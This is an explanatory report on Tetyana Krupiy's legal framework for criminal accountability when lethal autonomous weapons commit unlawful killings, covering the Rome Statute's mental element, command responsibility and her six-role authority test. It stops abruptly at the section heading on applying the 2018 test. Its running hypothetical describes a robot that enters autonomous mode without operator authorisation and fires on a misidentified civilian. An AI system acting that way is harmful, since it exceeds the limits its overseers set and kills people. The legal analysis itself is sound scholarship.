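# Tetyana Krupiy's distributed accountability framework for lethal autonomous weapons

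## Why an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon may leave no one to convict

Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy is a legal scholar who writes about how international law applies to weapons that run on artificial intelligence. In 2017, as a postdoctoral fellow at McGill University, she published the first of two articles on who should answer for the crimes that such weapons bring about. The second, "Regulating a Game Changer" (Georgetown Journal of International Law, 2018), proposes spreading criminal accountability for one such crime across six roles, from a senior political leader to the operator. Each person's accountability would be tied to the authority they exercised over the weapon or over how it was integrated with its operator.

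Krupiy wants to close what lawyers call the accountability gap, in which an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully but no human meets the conditions for criminal guilt. Some scholars deny that this can happen. The argument that it can is based mainly on the mental element of war crimes, meaning the intent and knowledge that a prosecutor must prove.

### The weapon and the running example

States have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to McDougall's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019), lawyers most often cite the definition in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human input, where "engage" means attack. In January 2023 the department replaced that text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*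 (2023). Human Rights Watch found in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the new directive revised the policy without changing it radically. The 2023 version may not last, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the think tank CSIS. In late July a legal commentary in Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as pending.

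A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and US policy classes it as semi-autonomous. In *Unravelling Power Dynamics in Organizations* (Loyola University Chicago International Law Review, 2017), Krupiy distinguishes the two by whether a human interprets the sensor data. A drone sends its pilot video and readings from sensors such as infrared cameras, and the pilot determines whether the person on the screen is a lawful target. A LAWS compares its sensor data with stored profiles and acts on the result.

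Krupiy considers systems that learn, with software that adjusts itself in response to new situations. These systems identify a target by estimating which of two hypotheses is more likely, for instance that a building is civilian or that it is military. Neither the programmer nor the operator can therefore be sure beforehand how the system will classify a target. It is also hard to find out afterwards why the system reached a particular result, because a neural network does not store its information in a form people can read.

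The 2017 article opens with an imagined case in which a force sends a robot to search an area for targets. An operator normally controls the robot remotely. The programmer wrote the software so that the robot could enter autonomous mode only with the operator's authorisation, but the software is so complex that the robot can switch without authorisation, which the developer did not anticipate. The robot does so, misclassifies a civilian as hostile, and fires.

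If the civilian dies, international law offers two separate routes, with different functions and legal tests. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state that breaches its international obligations owes reparation, which can include compensation. McDougall points out that the claimant need not prove that anyone intended the breach, so she sees no special difficulty in applying these rules to autonomous weapons. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, are less sure, because lawyers still disagree about whether an unintended incident of this sort is a breach.

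Individual criminal responsibility means that a person, as distinct from a state, can be tried and punished for an international crime. The judges at Nuremberg gave the classic reason for it: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Krupiy wants both states and individuals to be held responsible. The state would compensate the family of the person killed in her example, while prosecutions would deter officials from buying unreliable systems and armed groups from building them. The accountability gap concerns only criminal responsibility, so it would remain even if the state paid the family in full.

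### What a prosecutor has to prove

The obvious charge is the war crime of attacking civilians. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), it has five elements:

1. The accused directed an attack.
2. The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were taking no direct part in the hostilities.
3. The accused meant the attack to hit those civilians.
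4. The accused acted during an armed conflict, and the attack was connected with that conflict.
5. The accused was aware of the facts that established the existence of the conflict.

This crime does not require a death, although the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires death or injury. When someone has died, the prosecutor can also charge murder, or "wilful killing" in a conflict between states. The prosecutor must then prove that the accused killed a protected person, such as a civilian, and knew the facts that gave the victim protection.

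Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of a crime only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

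In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, the ICC's judges held that awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events means "virtual certainty". On the charge of attacking civilians, they also required proof that the accused meant the attack to strike civilians and was aware that they were civilians. McDougall applies the virtual certainty standard to the victim's status as well, and asks whether anyone who deploys an autonomous weapon could be virtually certain that the people it will hit are civilians.

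McDougall reads Article 30 as excluding liability for recklessness, *dolus eventualis* and negligence for the crimes at issue here, with exceptions for command responsibility and a few offences such as using child soldiers. A reckless person foresees that harm may follow and takes an unjustifiable risk of it. Under *dolus eventualis*, a similar concept in civil-law systems, the person foresees the harm and accepts it if it occurs. A negligent person fails to foresee harm that he or she should have foreseen.

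The exclusion is less settled for recklessness than for negligence. Additional Protocol I punishes "wilful" attacks on civilians, and both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia have interpreted that word to include recklessness. Bo and colleagues note that scholars still dispute whether "intentionally" in the Rome Statute's list of war crimes covers *dolus eventualis*. A commander who recklessly risked civilian lives could therefore be convicted by one court and acquitted by another. Some states go further and punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

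### The operator in the example

The operator deliberately deployed the robot to search under remote control, but it fired in a mode that the operator had not authorised. A defence lawyer would therefore deny that the operator directed this attack. The prosecutor's best reply is to treat the deployment itself as the attack, but the prosecutor must then show that the operator deployed the robot in order to hit civilians, and there is no evidence of that intent.

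The operator also lacked knowledge of the victim's status. The software classed the person as hostile without consulting the operator. Krupiy does not specify whether the operator was watching a video feed. An operator who was watching and made the same error as the machine could plead mistake of fact, a defence under Article 32 of the Rome Statute if the mistake negates the mental element.

On a murder charge, the prosecutor could argue that the operator knew a death would occur in the "ordinary course of events", without proving that killing was the operator's purpose. The prosecutor would have to show that the operator was virtually certain, when deploying the robot, that it would kill a protected person. The operator would therefore have had to foresee that the software would bypass the authorisation step, which even the developer had not foreseen, and that the robot would encounter a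 civilian and misidentify them.

A court that accepted recklessness as enough to convict would probably also acquit, since a reckless person must have seen the risk. McDougall considers a similar case, in which a weapon passes legal review and testing and then behaves in a way no one predicted. She doubts that using it would depart from what a reasonable person would do in the operator's place.

A prosecutor could also argue that the operator failed to stop the robot. But the robot may have gone from detection to firing too fast for anyone to step in, and the operator may have had no other source of information on which to overrule it. According to Bo and colleagues, lawyers also have not settled whether failing to halt an unlawful attack amounts to committing one, and the delegates who negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

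Small changes to the facts would leave someone to prosecute. An operator who gave the robot unlawful targeting instructions would have the intent the crime requires. If the robot had already switched modes and fired indiscriminately, McDougall thinks an officer who knew this and kept it in service would probably have the necessary mental element. She takes a similar view, at least for murder, of someone who sends a weapon known to be bad at recognising civilians into a crowded district. The accountability gap is therefore narrower than talk of "killer robots" suggests. It arises when everyone involved behaved acceptably, or at worst carelessly, and the system did something none of them expected.

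The programmer is no easier to convict than the operator. A programmer who secretly wrote the software to kill civilians would be guilty of committing the crime through the unwitting soldier who deployed it, but the one in Krupiy's example had built in a safeguard against what happened. A charge of aiding and abetting is difficult because it requires a principal offender, and here there is none. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

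### Command responsibility and *Mind the Gap*

Prosecutors have another doctrine for people who neither committed nor ordered a crime. Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Krupiy sets out its three elements as courts have developed them:

- a superior-subordinate relationship, military or civilian
- a superior who knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit a crime or had committed one
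- a failure by the superior to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the perpetrator

Command responsibility requires a superior-subordinate relationship, which judges find where the superior had effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's crimes. A formal appointment is not necessary. The subordinate must also have committed a crime, including its mental element. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable if they knew or "should have known" of the crimes. This test is close to negligence and far easier to meet than virtual certainty, which makes the doctrine attractive to anyone looking for a defendant in a case like Krupiy's.

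*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the best-known argument that it will not work. Much like the analysis of the operator above, the report finds that a person is directly responsible only for deploying the weapon with the intention of committing a crime. It adds that responsibility would be hard to prove, because the operator and a whole team of programmers all give the machine something like orders, and each can blame the others.

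Human Rights Watch then treats the weapon as if it were a soldier under command, and finds that command responsibility still does not apply. A robot cannot form intent, so it commits no crime that its commander could be liable for failing to prevent. In the running example, the operator probably committed no crime either, so there is probably no legal basis for holding the commander liable.

Even if courts waived that objection, a commander would still need some warning that a crime was likely, and according to the report, past incidents probably would not supply it. It is unclear whether one robot's error would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model, or whether mistaking a civilian for a fighter would give warning of a different failure, such as misjudging how much civilian harm an attack would cause. Even a commander with warning might be unable to act because communications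 had failed, the robot was too fast or only specialists could reprogram it, and punishing the robot afterwards would make no sense.

The report argues that civil lawsuits would not fill the gap either. In the United States, immunity protects the military from suits over its combat activities and policy choices, probably including its choice of weapons, and also protects many of its contractors. A scheme that compensated victims without proof of fault would not condemn anyone for the killing. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban these weapons. A ban goes further than the legal analysis alone requires, since legislators could instead change the criminal law, as Krupiy proposes.

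In 2018 the Group of Governmental Experts, the forum in which states discuss LAWS under a United Nations weapons convention, agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. As McDougall records, the group also agreed that humans must at all times remain accountable for decisions on the use of force, and that forces must operate new weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The group's 2019 guiding principles extended human responsibility to a weapon's whole life cycle, which includes its designers and buyers as well as its users. Neither the 2018 agreement nor the 2019 principles identify who should stand trial when a robot does something its operator never authorised and its programmer tried to prevent.

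## Krupiy's case that command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons

Krupiy's 2017 article in the Loyola University Chicago International Law Review concentrates on the relationship between superior and subordinate, whereas Human Rights Watch rejected command responsibility mainly because a robot cannot commit a crime. She asks whether anyone who builds, buys or uses a lethal autonomous weapon controls it as a superior controls a subordinate, and finds that almost nobody does when the weapon malfunctions. She then proposes her own rule, based on how organisations exercise power.

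Scholars such as Christopher Toscano, Heather Roff and Chantal Grut had argued that the existing doctrine of command responsibility was adequate for autonomous weapons. The dispute continues. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that command responsibility and the other established forms of liability must evolve to deal with autonomous warfare.

### A weapon or a subordinate?

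States treat a LAWS like any other weapon, which they must review for legality before use. Krupiy finds this too crude. She thinks the classification should depend on how the operator uses the system and how much control he or she keeps. She works from a scale of autonomy that Switzerland presented at a United Nations meeting in 2016. At the bottom, the system ranks data and the operator interprets the results, much as with a conventional weapon. Higher up, the operator sets a mission and the system carries it out, but it shows the operator its plan so that he or she can override it. Above that, it shows the operator nothing, and at the top it starts missions based on its own assessment of its surroundings.

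A highly autonomous system would take over work that operators do today. The Israeli Harop, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks sources of heat and radar signals, has a camera that lets an operator check that it is not about to hit a civilian object. A LAWS near the top of the Swiss scale would collect and interpret information, plan the attack, check that it was lawful and release the weapon. Its operator would resemble a commander who gives soldiers a goal and lets them decide how to reach it.

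Krupiy nevertheless denies that a LAWS is a subordinate. Soldiers must disobey manifestly illegal orders, which requires judgement about values that a machine does not understand. A soldier who found a child in a well would weigh the rescue against the delay to the mission, whereas a LAWS could respond properly only if its algorithm and past data had equipped it to do so. Krupiy also considers the opposing argument that training turns soldiers into machines. The anthropologist Eyal Ben-Ari quotes an Israeli paratrooper who described working "like a robot". Krupiy replies that Israeli commanders speak with contempt of soldiers who carry out orders without thinking.

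She concludes that LAWS belong in their own category for now, and that states should write a new treaty for them. A machine that could reflect on its beliefs would have a stronger claim to be treated like a person. In *Regulating a Game Changer*, Krupiy (2018) likewise opposes redefining moral agency to include LAWS.

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, sees no need for the extra category. She argues that soldiers and weapons differ in kind because soldiers have legal obligations and weapons cannot, and that an autonomous weapon is still a weapon. Her view is simpler, and Krupiy's case against command responsibility holds under it too, because something that is not a subordinate has no superior, however the law classifies it. The separate category matters more to Krupiy's later argument, where it is one of her reasons for replacing effective control with a looser concept.

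### Who has effective control?

Krupiy takes the analysis further because effective control depends on what a person can do, and some people can affect a LAWS considerably. Judges look for signs of effective control such as the power to give binding orders and an expectation of obedience. In the Bemba case, the ICC also counted control over weapons and the capacity to change the command structure as signs.

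Krupiy accepts the Red Cross's view that the doctrine covers an operator who instructs a LAWS to commit a crime, because an operator has effective control as long as the software carries out his or her instructions. A prosecutor could, however, more simply charge the operator with the crime itself. The operator loses effective control when components of the software interact in a way nobody expected. A commander can discipline a disobedient soldier and notice warning signs such as violent behaviour or inflammatory talk, whereas an operator gets a warning only if the system displays one. The 2012 US directive required that the interface show the system's status and that operators be trained to shut it down, but not that they understand the software. When a LAWS malfunctions, its operator therefore has effective control only after an alert.

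Command responsibility can apply to the use of LAWS because commanders supervise the operators. A commander who lets operators misuse a LAWS or tamper with it is liable, and so is the leader of an armed group who does the same. Malfunctions are different. The judges in the Ministries case at Nuremberg limited a superior's responsibility to matters within his official competence, and Krupiy reasons that the technical design of a robot lies outside a commander's. Spadaro similarly applies the doctrine to superiors only when the operators, programmers or developers under them commit crimes.

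Krupiy's analysis deals mostly with the government employees who build the weapon. Programmers resemble superiors in some ways, because they write the instructions that the machine follows and build in the law of war, much as an officer teaches it to recruits. But programs run to millions of lines, and no member of a team knows the whole program. In the Nahimana case, the tribunal for Rwanda held that a seat on a collective body, such as a board of directors, does not prove effective control. The person must have had the power to take measures to prevent the crime. Krupiy concludes that even someone who wrote half the code would have that power only hypothetically.

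Krupiy first calls the head programmer's authority "sufficient" for effective control, then calls that conclusion premature. The head programmer can remove unsuitable components, approve the design and direct the team. The judges in the Orić case held that a superior need not know who the perpetrators were, so by analogy a head programmer need not know how every component behaves. But on her reading, the test also presupposes that a superior can monitor subordinates and notice that a crime is coming. A learning system alters its software in the field, and one person cannot watch every machine the organisation has built. Testing beforehand does not solve the problem, because no simulation covers every battlefield situation and small changes can accumulate until the software reorganises itself. The law also requires control at the time of the crime, when the armed forces, rather than the head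 programmer, have the weapon.

Courts have convicted generals who were far from the scene and knew little about how the crimes unfolded. Krupiy argues that a general controls distant soldiers through a chain of command, in which each superior has effective control over the next person down. No one has that control over a lethal autonomous weapon, she argues, because even the soldiers who supervise it cannot reliably predict what it will do. For the same reason, command responsibility does not reach anyone above the head programmer, including the officials who certify the weapon.

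Krupiy concedes that staff could have effective control over a LAWS if recording devices let them follow how it reaches its results, and that a head programmer who controlled those staff could have it too. This concedes too much on her own premises, because even a perfectly monitored LAWS could not form the intent that makes a subordinate guilty. Spadaro avoids the difficulty by treating control over a tool as different in kind from control over a person, and adds that the inability to punish a machine is enough to rule out effective control over it.

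According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias hold that a superior can be liable once the machine has carried out the physical part of a crime, such as attacking civilians, even though the mental element is missing. They reason that a superior stays liable when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

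Krupiy argues that command responsibility fits little better when a private company makes the weapon. The tribunal for Rwanda convicted Musema, the manager of a tea factory, for failing to prevent his employees from committing genocide, so the doctrine can apply to business managers. Some scholars have extended it to executives of private military companies, who can hire and dismiss their personnel. But a contractor in the field answers to a supervisor, while nobody at the manufacturer is likely to oversee a LAWS after its sale. Corporate managers control finances and structure, which are signs of effective control, but none of their subordinates controls the weapon. Krupiy calls this "paradoxical" because the doctrine exists to secure compliance with the law of war, and the people who make the weapon are arguably best placed to prevent unlawful attacks.

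The scholar Geoffrey Corn proposed modifying the doctrine of command responsibility to cover procurement officials because they decide whether a LAWS is fit to buy. The current doctrine does not cover them because they rarely command anyone involved and neither instruct nor monitor the machine.

### What Krupiy takes from Foucault

Krupiy turns to the French philosopher Michel Foucault for a looser concept than effective control. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) describes power as acting on other people's actions. A person exercises it by shaping what others can do or are likely to do, which need not involve force or consent. Institutions such as schools, workshops and armies do this by combining practical tasks, communication and unequal relationships. A school, for instance, uses lessons, surveillance, rewards and a hierarchy.

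This lets Krupiy include influence that does not appear in any chain of command. A director who never speaks to a programmer may still decide how much money goes to testing, which reports reach management and what conduct the company punishes. Those decisions narrow what the programmer is likely to do.

Krupiy traces the relationships of power upward from the machine. The programmers jointly exercise power over the LAWS, because their software limits what it can do. The head programmer exercises power over them, managers over the head programmer, and top managers over the managers. Timing is no longer an obstacle to the argument, because the machine is still running their software when it malfunctions. Foucault held that power presupposes someone who could refuse to comply, and Krupiy likens a LAWS that behaves unexpectedly to a person who refuses.

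Foucault's essay does not support that comparison. He separates power over people from "capacity", the ability to use, modify or destroy things, and he insists that anyone subject to power remain "a person who acts". Krupiy replies that a programmer cannot know what a learning machine will do, so the programmer's relationship to it is more like a relationship to a person than to an object. She considers the machine's lack of agency irrelevant because she is interested only in the mechanism of power. But for Foucault the free subject is part of that mechanism, and where causes determine everything he sees physical constraint rather than a relationship of power. His account fits the links between people in an organisation well, but not the link between programmers and the machine, which Krupiy would do better to base on the fact that they wrote the software.

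Krupiy admits that the theory also covers too many people. Under it, if an operator orders a LAWS to shoot a civilian, the programmer whose software executes the order exercises power jointly with the operator. Convicting both would violate the principle of personal culpability, under which people are not liable for crimes they took no part in. Giving the order is like pulling the trigger of a rifle, she writes, and the law does not normally punish the maker of a lawful product for a buyer's crime. She therefore supplements Foucault with other research on organisations.

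### Companies, armed groups and buyers

Many companies have become less hierarchical since Foucault wrote, and staff and managers influence each other. Krupiy argues that leaders still have more influence because they shape the group to which employees feel they belong. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela holds that committed members judge their options by the group's goals and values. According to the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, members of close-knit groups also enforce norms themselves, by telling each other who has broken them. Ellickson's account concerns groups of equals, but Krupiy applies it to companies too. From research on Japanese firms and Nigerian insurers, she concludes that the pattern is not limited to the West.

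Krupiy therefore places responsibility on the senior leaders who set a company's structure, goals and norms, including each director who voted for the relevant decision. For the head programmer, she borrows a test from the scholar Cassandra Steer, which asks who had "control over the deliberative process of the collective". A head programmer who dominated the choice of design meets this test. If the head programmer instead warned that the machine might learn from the enemy's conduct to attack civilians, and the director marketed it anyway, Krupiy would hold the director accountable. She excludes ordinary programmers who wrote part of the code without knowing the whole. She draws partly on the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret, who regards blame as a finite resource, so that blaming everyone amounts to blaming nobody.

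Rebel groups rely on similar loyalties. The anthropologist William Murphy found that commanders in Liberia and Sierra Leone gave child soldiers protection and economic help in return for fighting, and that those in Sierra Leone called themselves the children's new fathers. According to the anthropologist Brian McQuinn, the brigades fighting the Qaddafi regime in Libya in 2011 elected their commanders, who made decisions by consensus and enjoyed strong allegiance. Krupiy extends the argument to terrorist networks whose leaders set goals and give only general guidance. In all these cases, she would hold accountable whoever determines a group's structure, identity, norms and membership, along with a programmer who dominated the discussion of the weapon's design.

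Here she overstates the contrast with command responsibility. As she notes, judges accept an informal hierarchy, so an elected commander whom fighters obey could already count as a superior. But the doctrine does not cover a leader who inspires and organises a network but cannot prevent or punish a particular crime.

Procurement officials can influence a design without meeting the designers, because companies build what they expect the government to buy. When officials and designers work together, each influences the other. Krupiy still considers the officials dominant, because they choose the supplier and can settle for the next-best product. Her argument is least convincing when a company has no real competitor, and she grants that the company then has more bargaining power.

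She also accepts that officials do not exercise power over the LAWS when it malfunctions, but argues that they are still responsible because they took the risk of buying a system knowing that its programmers could not fully foresee its behaviour. Her ground for blaming them has shifted from power to risk-taking, which already exists in criminal law as recklessness.

### The attribution rule of 2017

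One option Krupiy considers is to amend command responsibility, so that the ability to set an organisation's goals, structure and norms would count as a sign of effective control. For LAWS she prefers a new rule, which she offers as an example. It applies when a LAWS brings about an international crime because it was unreliable or behaved in a way its developers did not intend. The rule attributes the crime to anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

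1. The person played a "substantial" role in deciding to develop and manufacture the LAWS, and in designing how the organisation governs itself and operates. This includes its strategy, resources, division of roles, lines of communication, norms and discipline.
2. The person had "substantial" input, through direct or indirect communication, into the decision about the system's architecture or design, or controlled the group's deliberations about it.
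3. The person had a "material" ability both to learn, by supervising the system, that it was about to bring about a crime, and to end the mission.

These conditions fit organisational leaders, head programmers and operators respectively. Krupiy also wants to hold procurement officials accountable, but the rule clearly covers them only if they influenced the design, for instance through published specifications. An official who bought a finished product seems to fall outside the rule. Krupiy's conclusion also names commanders, whom the rule covers only if they could supervise the system and stop it themselves.

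Krupiy's treatment of the mental element is tentative. She regards it as uncontroversial to prosecute people who meet the rule and acted with intent or recklessness, though McDougall reads the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness for the crimes at issue. For senior leaders, head programmers and procurement officials, Krupiy suggests a test like the one for command responsibility. A head programmer with substantial input into the design of a LAWS could be guilty if he or she knew, or had reason to know, of a real risk that it might trigger a war crime.

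In the running example, where the robot enters autonomous mode without authorisation, the verdict on the head programmer would depend on how specifically the court described the risk. If the prosecutor had to show that the programmer had reason to foresee this particular failure, the court might well acquit, and the accountability gap would remain. If a general risk of unpredictable behaviour were enough, almost any head programmer would be guilty, since learning systems, as Krupiy argues throughout, carry that risk. She does not choose between the two readings.

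### From describing power to assigning guilt

Foucault, Tuomela and Ellickson help to explain why people act as an organisation wants, but Krupiy needs a further premise to establish whether someone who shaped those actions deserves punishment. She offers deterrence as one such premise. Programmers, leaders and buyers can all do something to prevent unlawful attacks, and the threat of prosecution might make them do it. Deterrence is a good reason to regulate them, but it does not show that each is guilty of a war crime.

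When the theory of power gives an unwelcome answer, Krupiy corrects it with principles from criminal law. Personal culpability protects a programmer when an operator misuses a reliable machine, Steer's test protects a head programmer who did not dominate the decision, and the mental element is supposed to protect anyone else who is not blameworthy enough. An investigator can use the theory to choose whose decisions to examine, but a court cannot use it to decide whom to convict.

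Krupiy defends the rule by comparing it with command responsibility, which also imposes liability throughout a hierarchy. But that doctrine punishes a superior only for failing to take necessary and reasonable measures, and her conditions for leaders and designers do not require such a failure. A director who paid for years of testing and one who cancelled the tests could both have played a "substantial" role in developing the weapon, and only the mental element, which is unfinished, would distinguish them. The prosecutor also does not have to trace the software error to anything the accused did, because Krupiy thinks opaque systems make this impossible. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring proof that the accused neglected a defined duty, such as testing the system or reporting known faults. Courts could still look beyond the formal chain of command.

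## The 2018 framework: six roles and a test of authority

The 2017 article ends with three alternative conditions for attributing a crime. In *Regulating a Game Changer*, Krupiy instead lists six roles and proposes one criterion, authority, for deciding whether the people in those roles should answer for a crime that a LAWS brings about. The article has two abstracts, one in the journal and a shorter one on Tilburg University's research portal, and they word the criterion differently in a way that could determine who stands trial.

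### Why the machine cannot be the defendant

Krupiy rejects the idea of filling the accountability gap by blaming the weapon. She thinks that redefining moral agency (the capacity to act rightly or wrongly and to deserve blame) to include LAWS would work against the goals of international criminal law. The idea has some appeal because, as Hughes observes in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (2020), autonomous weapons act as both weapons and fighters.

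Neither abstract explains the link, but the traditional purposes of international criminal courts, deterrence and retribution, suggest one. The threat of prison cannot deter a machine that has no stake in its own future. Engineers can repair a robot that has killed a civilian, but retribution requires someone who deserves to suffer. Convicting the robot would also let every human in the case blame it instead. The Nuremberg judges' remark about men and abstract entities, as Stamp recalls in *Assessments of Liability for Violations of International Law* (2021), answered the argument that international law governs states and not individuals. That argument would have shielded individuals behind the state, and prosecuting a robot would shield them in much the same way.

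Deterrence is a contested goal even for human defendants. *Trials as messages of justice* rejects it as the main rationale for international trials because members of groups that commit atrocities respond more to peers and superiors on the spot than to "mild and nebulous judicial threats". This objection is strongest for fighters in the field. The threat of prosecution is more likely to influence manufacturers and defence officials because they make decisions about a weapon long before it kills anyone, usually at a desk and with legal advice.

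Krupiy objects to *redefining* moral agency. Her objection does not apply to a future machine that met the existing definition, a possibility she had left open in 2017.

### The six roles

Krupiy names the six roles in both abstracts without describing the work of each, but their contributions to the weapon's conduct are not hard to infer:

- **Senior political leader.** This person can decide whether the state acquires autonomous weapons, and whether it enters a conflict in which its forces will use them.
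- **Senior defence official who sets policy on LAWS.** Such a policy can restrict the weapon's use long before any mission. Coppersmith, in *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, notes that the US Department of Defense limits when and how autonomous weapons may act.
- **Weapon manufacturer.** The manufacturer turns a requirement into a product, and controls the money and time available for testing it.
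- **Weapon designer.** According to the legal scholar Marta Bo, whose work the Asser Institute's *In or out of control* presents, programmers partly decide how an autonomous weapon implements the law of war. She argues that their control may continue after someone else starts operating the weapon.
- **Military commander.** The commander chooses the mission, the place and the people. A political declaration on military AI asks commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making conscious decisions in each context, informed by how the system functions, their training on it, and what they know of the target and surroundings.
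- **Operator.** The operator activates the weapon, gives it instructions and, where the design allows, watches it and intervenes.

In the shorter abstract, the second person is a "senior Department of Defense official", which suggests that Krupiy had the United States in mind, though the role exists in any large military. The list has no separate entry for procurement officials, who were prominent in the 2017 article. It also has none for the lawyers and engineers who review a weapon before its use, whom Hughes includes among the "layers of control" over autonomous weapons. It is unclear from either abstract whether the list is exhaustive. If it is not, some of these people might still qualify under the authority test.

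### The matrix of relations

Krupiy names six people because she sees a LAWS as being in a "matrix of relations" with them, by which she means that they and the weapon operate interdependently. The six are also in such a matrix with each other, because the conduct of each is connected with that of the rest.

The robot's authorisation step in the running example shows how this could work. A defence official might have made the step compulsory, a manufacturer would have paid for it and a designer would have written it. The commander would then have planned missions assuming that it worked, and the operator would have relied on it. A weakness introduced by any of them limits what the others can do. Complaints from operators may in turn lead the manufacturer to change the software.

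More recent work supports this description. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that errors by autonomous weapons in war will probably result from a chain of human and mechanical errors. On this view, lawyers should ask who is accountable for the errors of the whole system instead of comparing the machine's mistakes with a soldier's. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on liability for international crimes, likewise describes a degree of machine control beyond which it is unreasonable to claim that the operator alone decided to strike.

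Schulzke proposed distributing responsibility before Krupiy did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody, including the creators, the commanders and the robot itself, could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous robot does. Schulzke replied in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the problem could be solved within the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. Krupiy's matrix does not depend on a chain of command. A manufacturer and an operator may never give each other orders, but each affects what the other can do with the weapon.

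If interdependence were the only test, far too many people would be accountable. The mechanic who charges the robot's batteries and the technician who maintains its radio link also affect whether it works. Krupiy therefore needs a criterion to separate the people who should answer for a crime from those who contributed to the conditions for it.

### Criminal accountability, and who counts as the manufacturer

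The framework concerns criminal accountability for international crimes. It does not determine whether the state owes reparation or whether the victim's family can sue. Reparation and civil suits serve a different purpose from a criminal trial, which, as Crootof explains in *War torts*, is held to decide whether someone is guilty of a moral wrong.

This affects the meaning of "manufacturer", because a company can pay damages but cannot go to prison. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies at all. *Corporate Accountability for Severe and Systematic Human Rights Violations* argues that states would have to amend Article 25 of the Rome Statute to include "legal persons", meaning entities such as companies that have legal rights and duties. The journal's abstract of Krupiy's paper refers to all six as "individuals", and in both abstracts the test is whether "the individual" exercised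 authority, so "manufacturer" most naturally means the company's officers, or the owner of a small firm.

A legislator could go further and allow the company to be prosecuted as well. *Corporate Accountability for Severe and Systematic Human Rights Violations* recommends judging a corporation by its own policies, procedures and checks, without tracing the fault to a particular employee. This approach would suit software that no single employee fully understands. It would add to Krupiy's framework, which is about people.

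### The two limbs of the test

Krupiy's test is whether a person exercised authority "in the circumstances" over two things. The first is the LAWS, either directly or through another person. An operator who sends the weapon on a mission exercises authority directly, while a commander who orders the operator to do so exercises it through another person. The phrase "through another person" recalls Article 25 of the Rome Statute, under which someone can commit a crime through another person even if the other person is innocent. In Krupiy's test, however, someone exercises authority through another person, who need not have carried out a crime.

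The second limb is how the LAWS was integrated with its operator, which directs attention to whoever arranged that integration. This plausibly includes what the screen shows, how long the operator has to cancel an attack, how control passes between human and machine, what training operators receive and how many weapons each must supervise. A weapon with accurate sensors could still be dangerous if its operator had two seconds to review each target.

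The test also requires that a person *exercised* authority, so a senior title should not be enough. The person must have done so *in the circumstances*, which seems to require a connection with the events that led to the crime. A minister who took office the day before the attack and made no decision about the weapon would presumably not meet the test.

### "And" or "or"

The journal's abstract joins the two parts of the test with "and", which would require a person to have exercised authority over both the weapon and its integration with the operator. The Tilburg abstract joins them with "or", so either is enough. Its criteria also "include" these two, which leaves room for others.

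An instructor who designed the training course for operators but had no say over the weapon or its missions would fall within the test if its conditions were joined by "or", but not if they were joined by "and". Operators direct the weapon but seldom decide what information it shows them or when it may act alone, so a strict reading of "and" would also exclude most of them, even though the operator is one of Krupiy's six roles.

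The journal's wording is preferable because it accompanies the published article. It can include operators if "integration" covers how people work with the machine in practice as well as how engineers designed the interface. An operator who routinely skips a required check changes the integration in that sense. But both wordings are summaries, and the legal test Krupiy proposes in the article's conclusion would take precedence over them.

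### How this authority is wider than command responsibility

Krupiy states that LAWS require a wider understanding of authority than command responsibility does. As worded, the first limb of her test counts authority over the weapon itself, whereas command responsibility concerns authority over people. The second limb has no equivalent in the doctrine, because the power to choose an interface is not a power to prevent or punish crimes.

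Neither abstract requires a subordinate who committed a crime or the ability to stop the weapon at the moment of attack, requirements that blocked most prosecutions in the 2017 analysis. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would stay closer to existing law and have judges adapt command responsibility and the rules on accomplices. Their case study is the use of decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel in Gaza.

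The extra breadth has the same drawback as in the 2017 rule, since a person could meet the authority test by making a sensible decision that turned out badly. As the abstracts describe it, the test identifies who might have to answer for a crime. To convict, a court would still need proof of the mental element or a new rule about fault.

### The test applied to the robot

The running example, in which the robot fires at a civilian after switching modes without authorisation, comes from the 2017 article, so the results of applying the 2018 test to it are this report's inferences, not Krupiy's conclusions.

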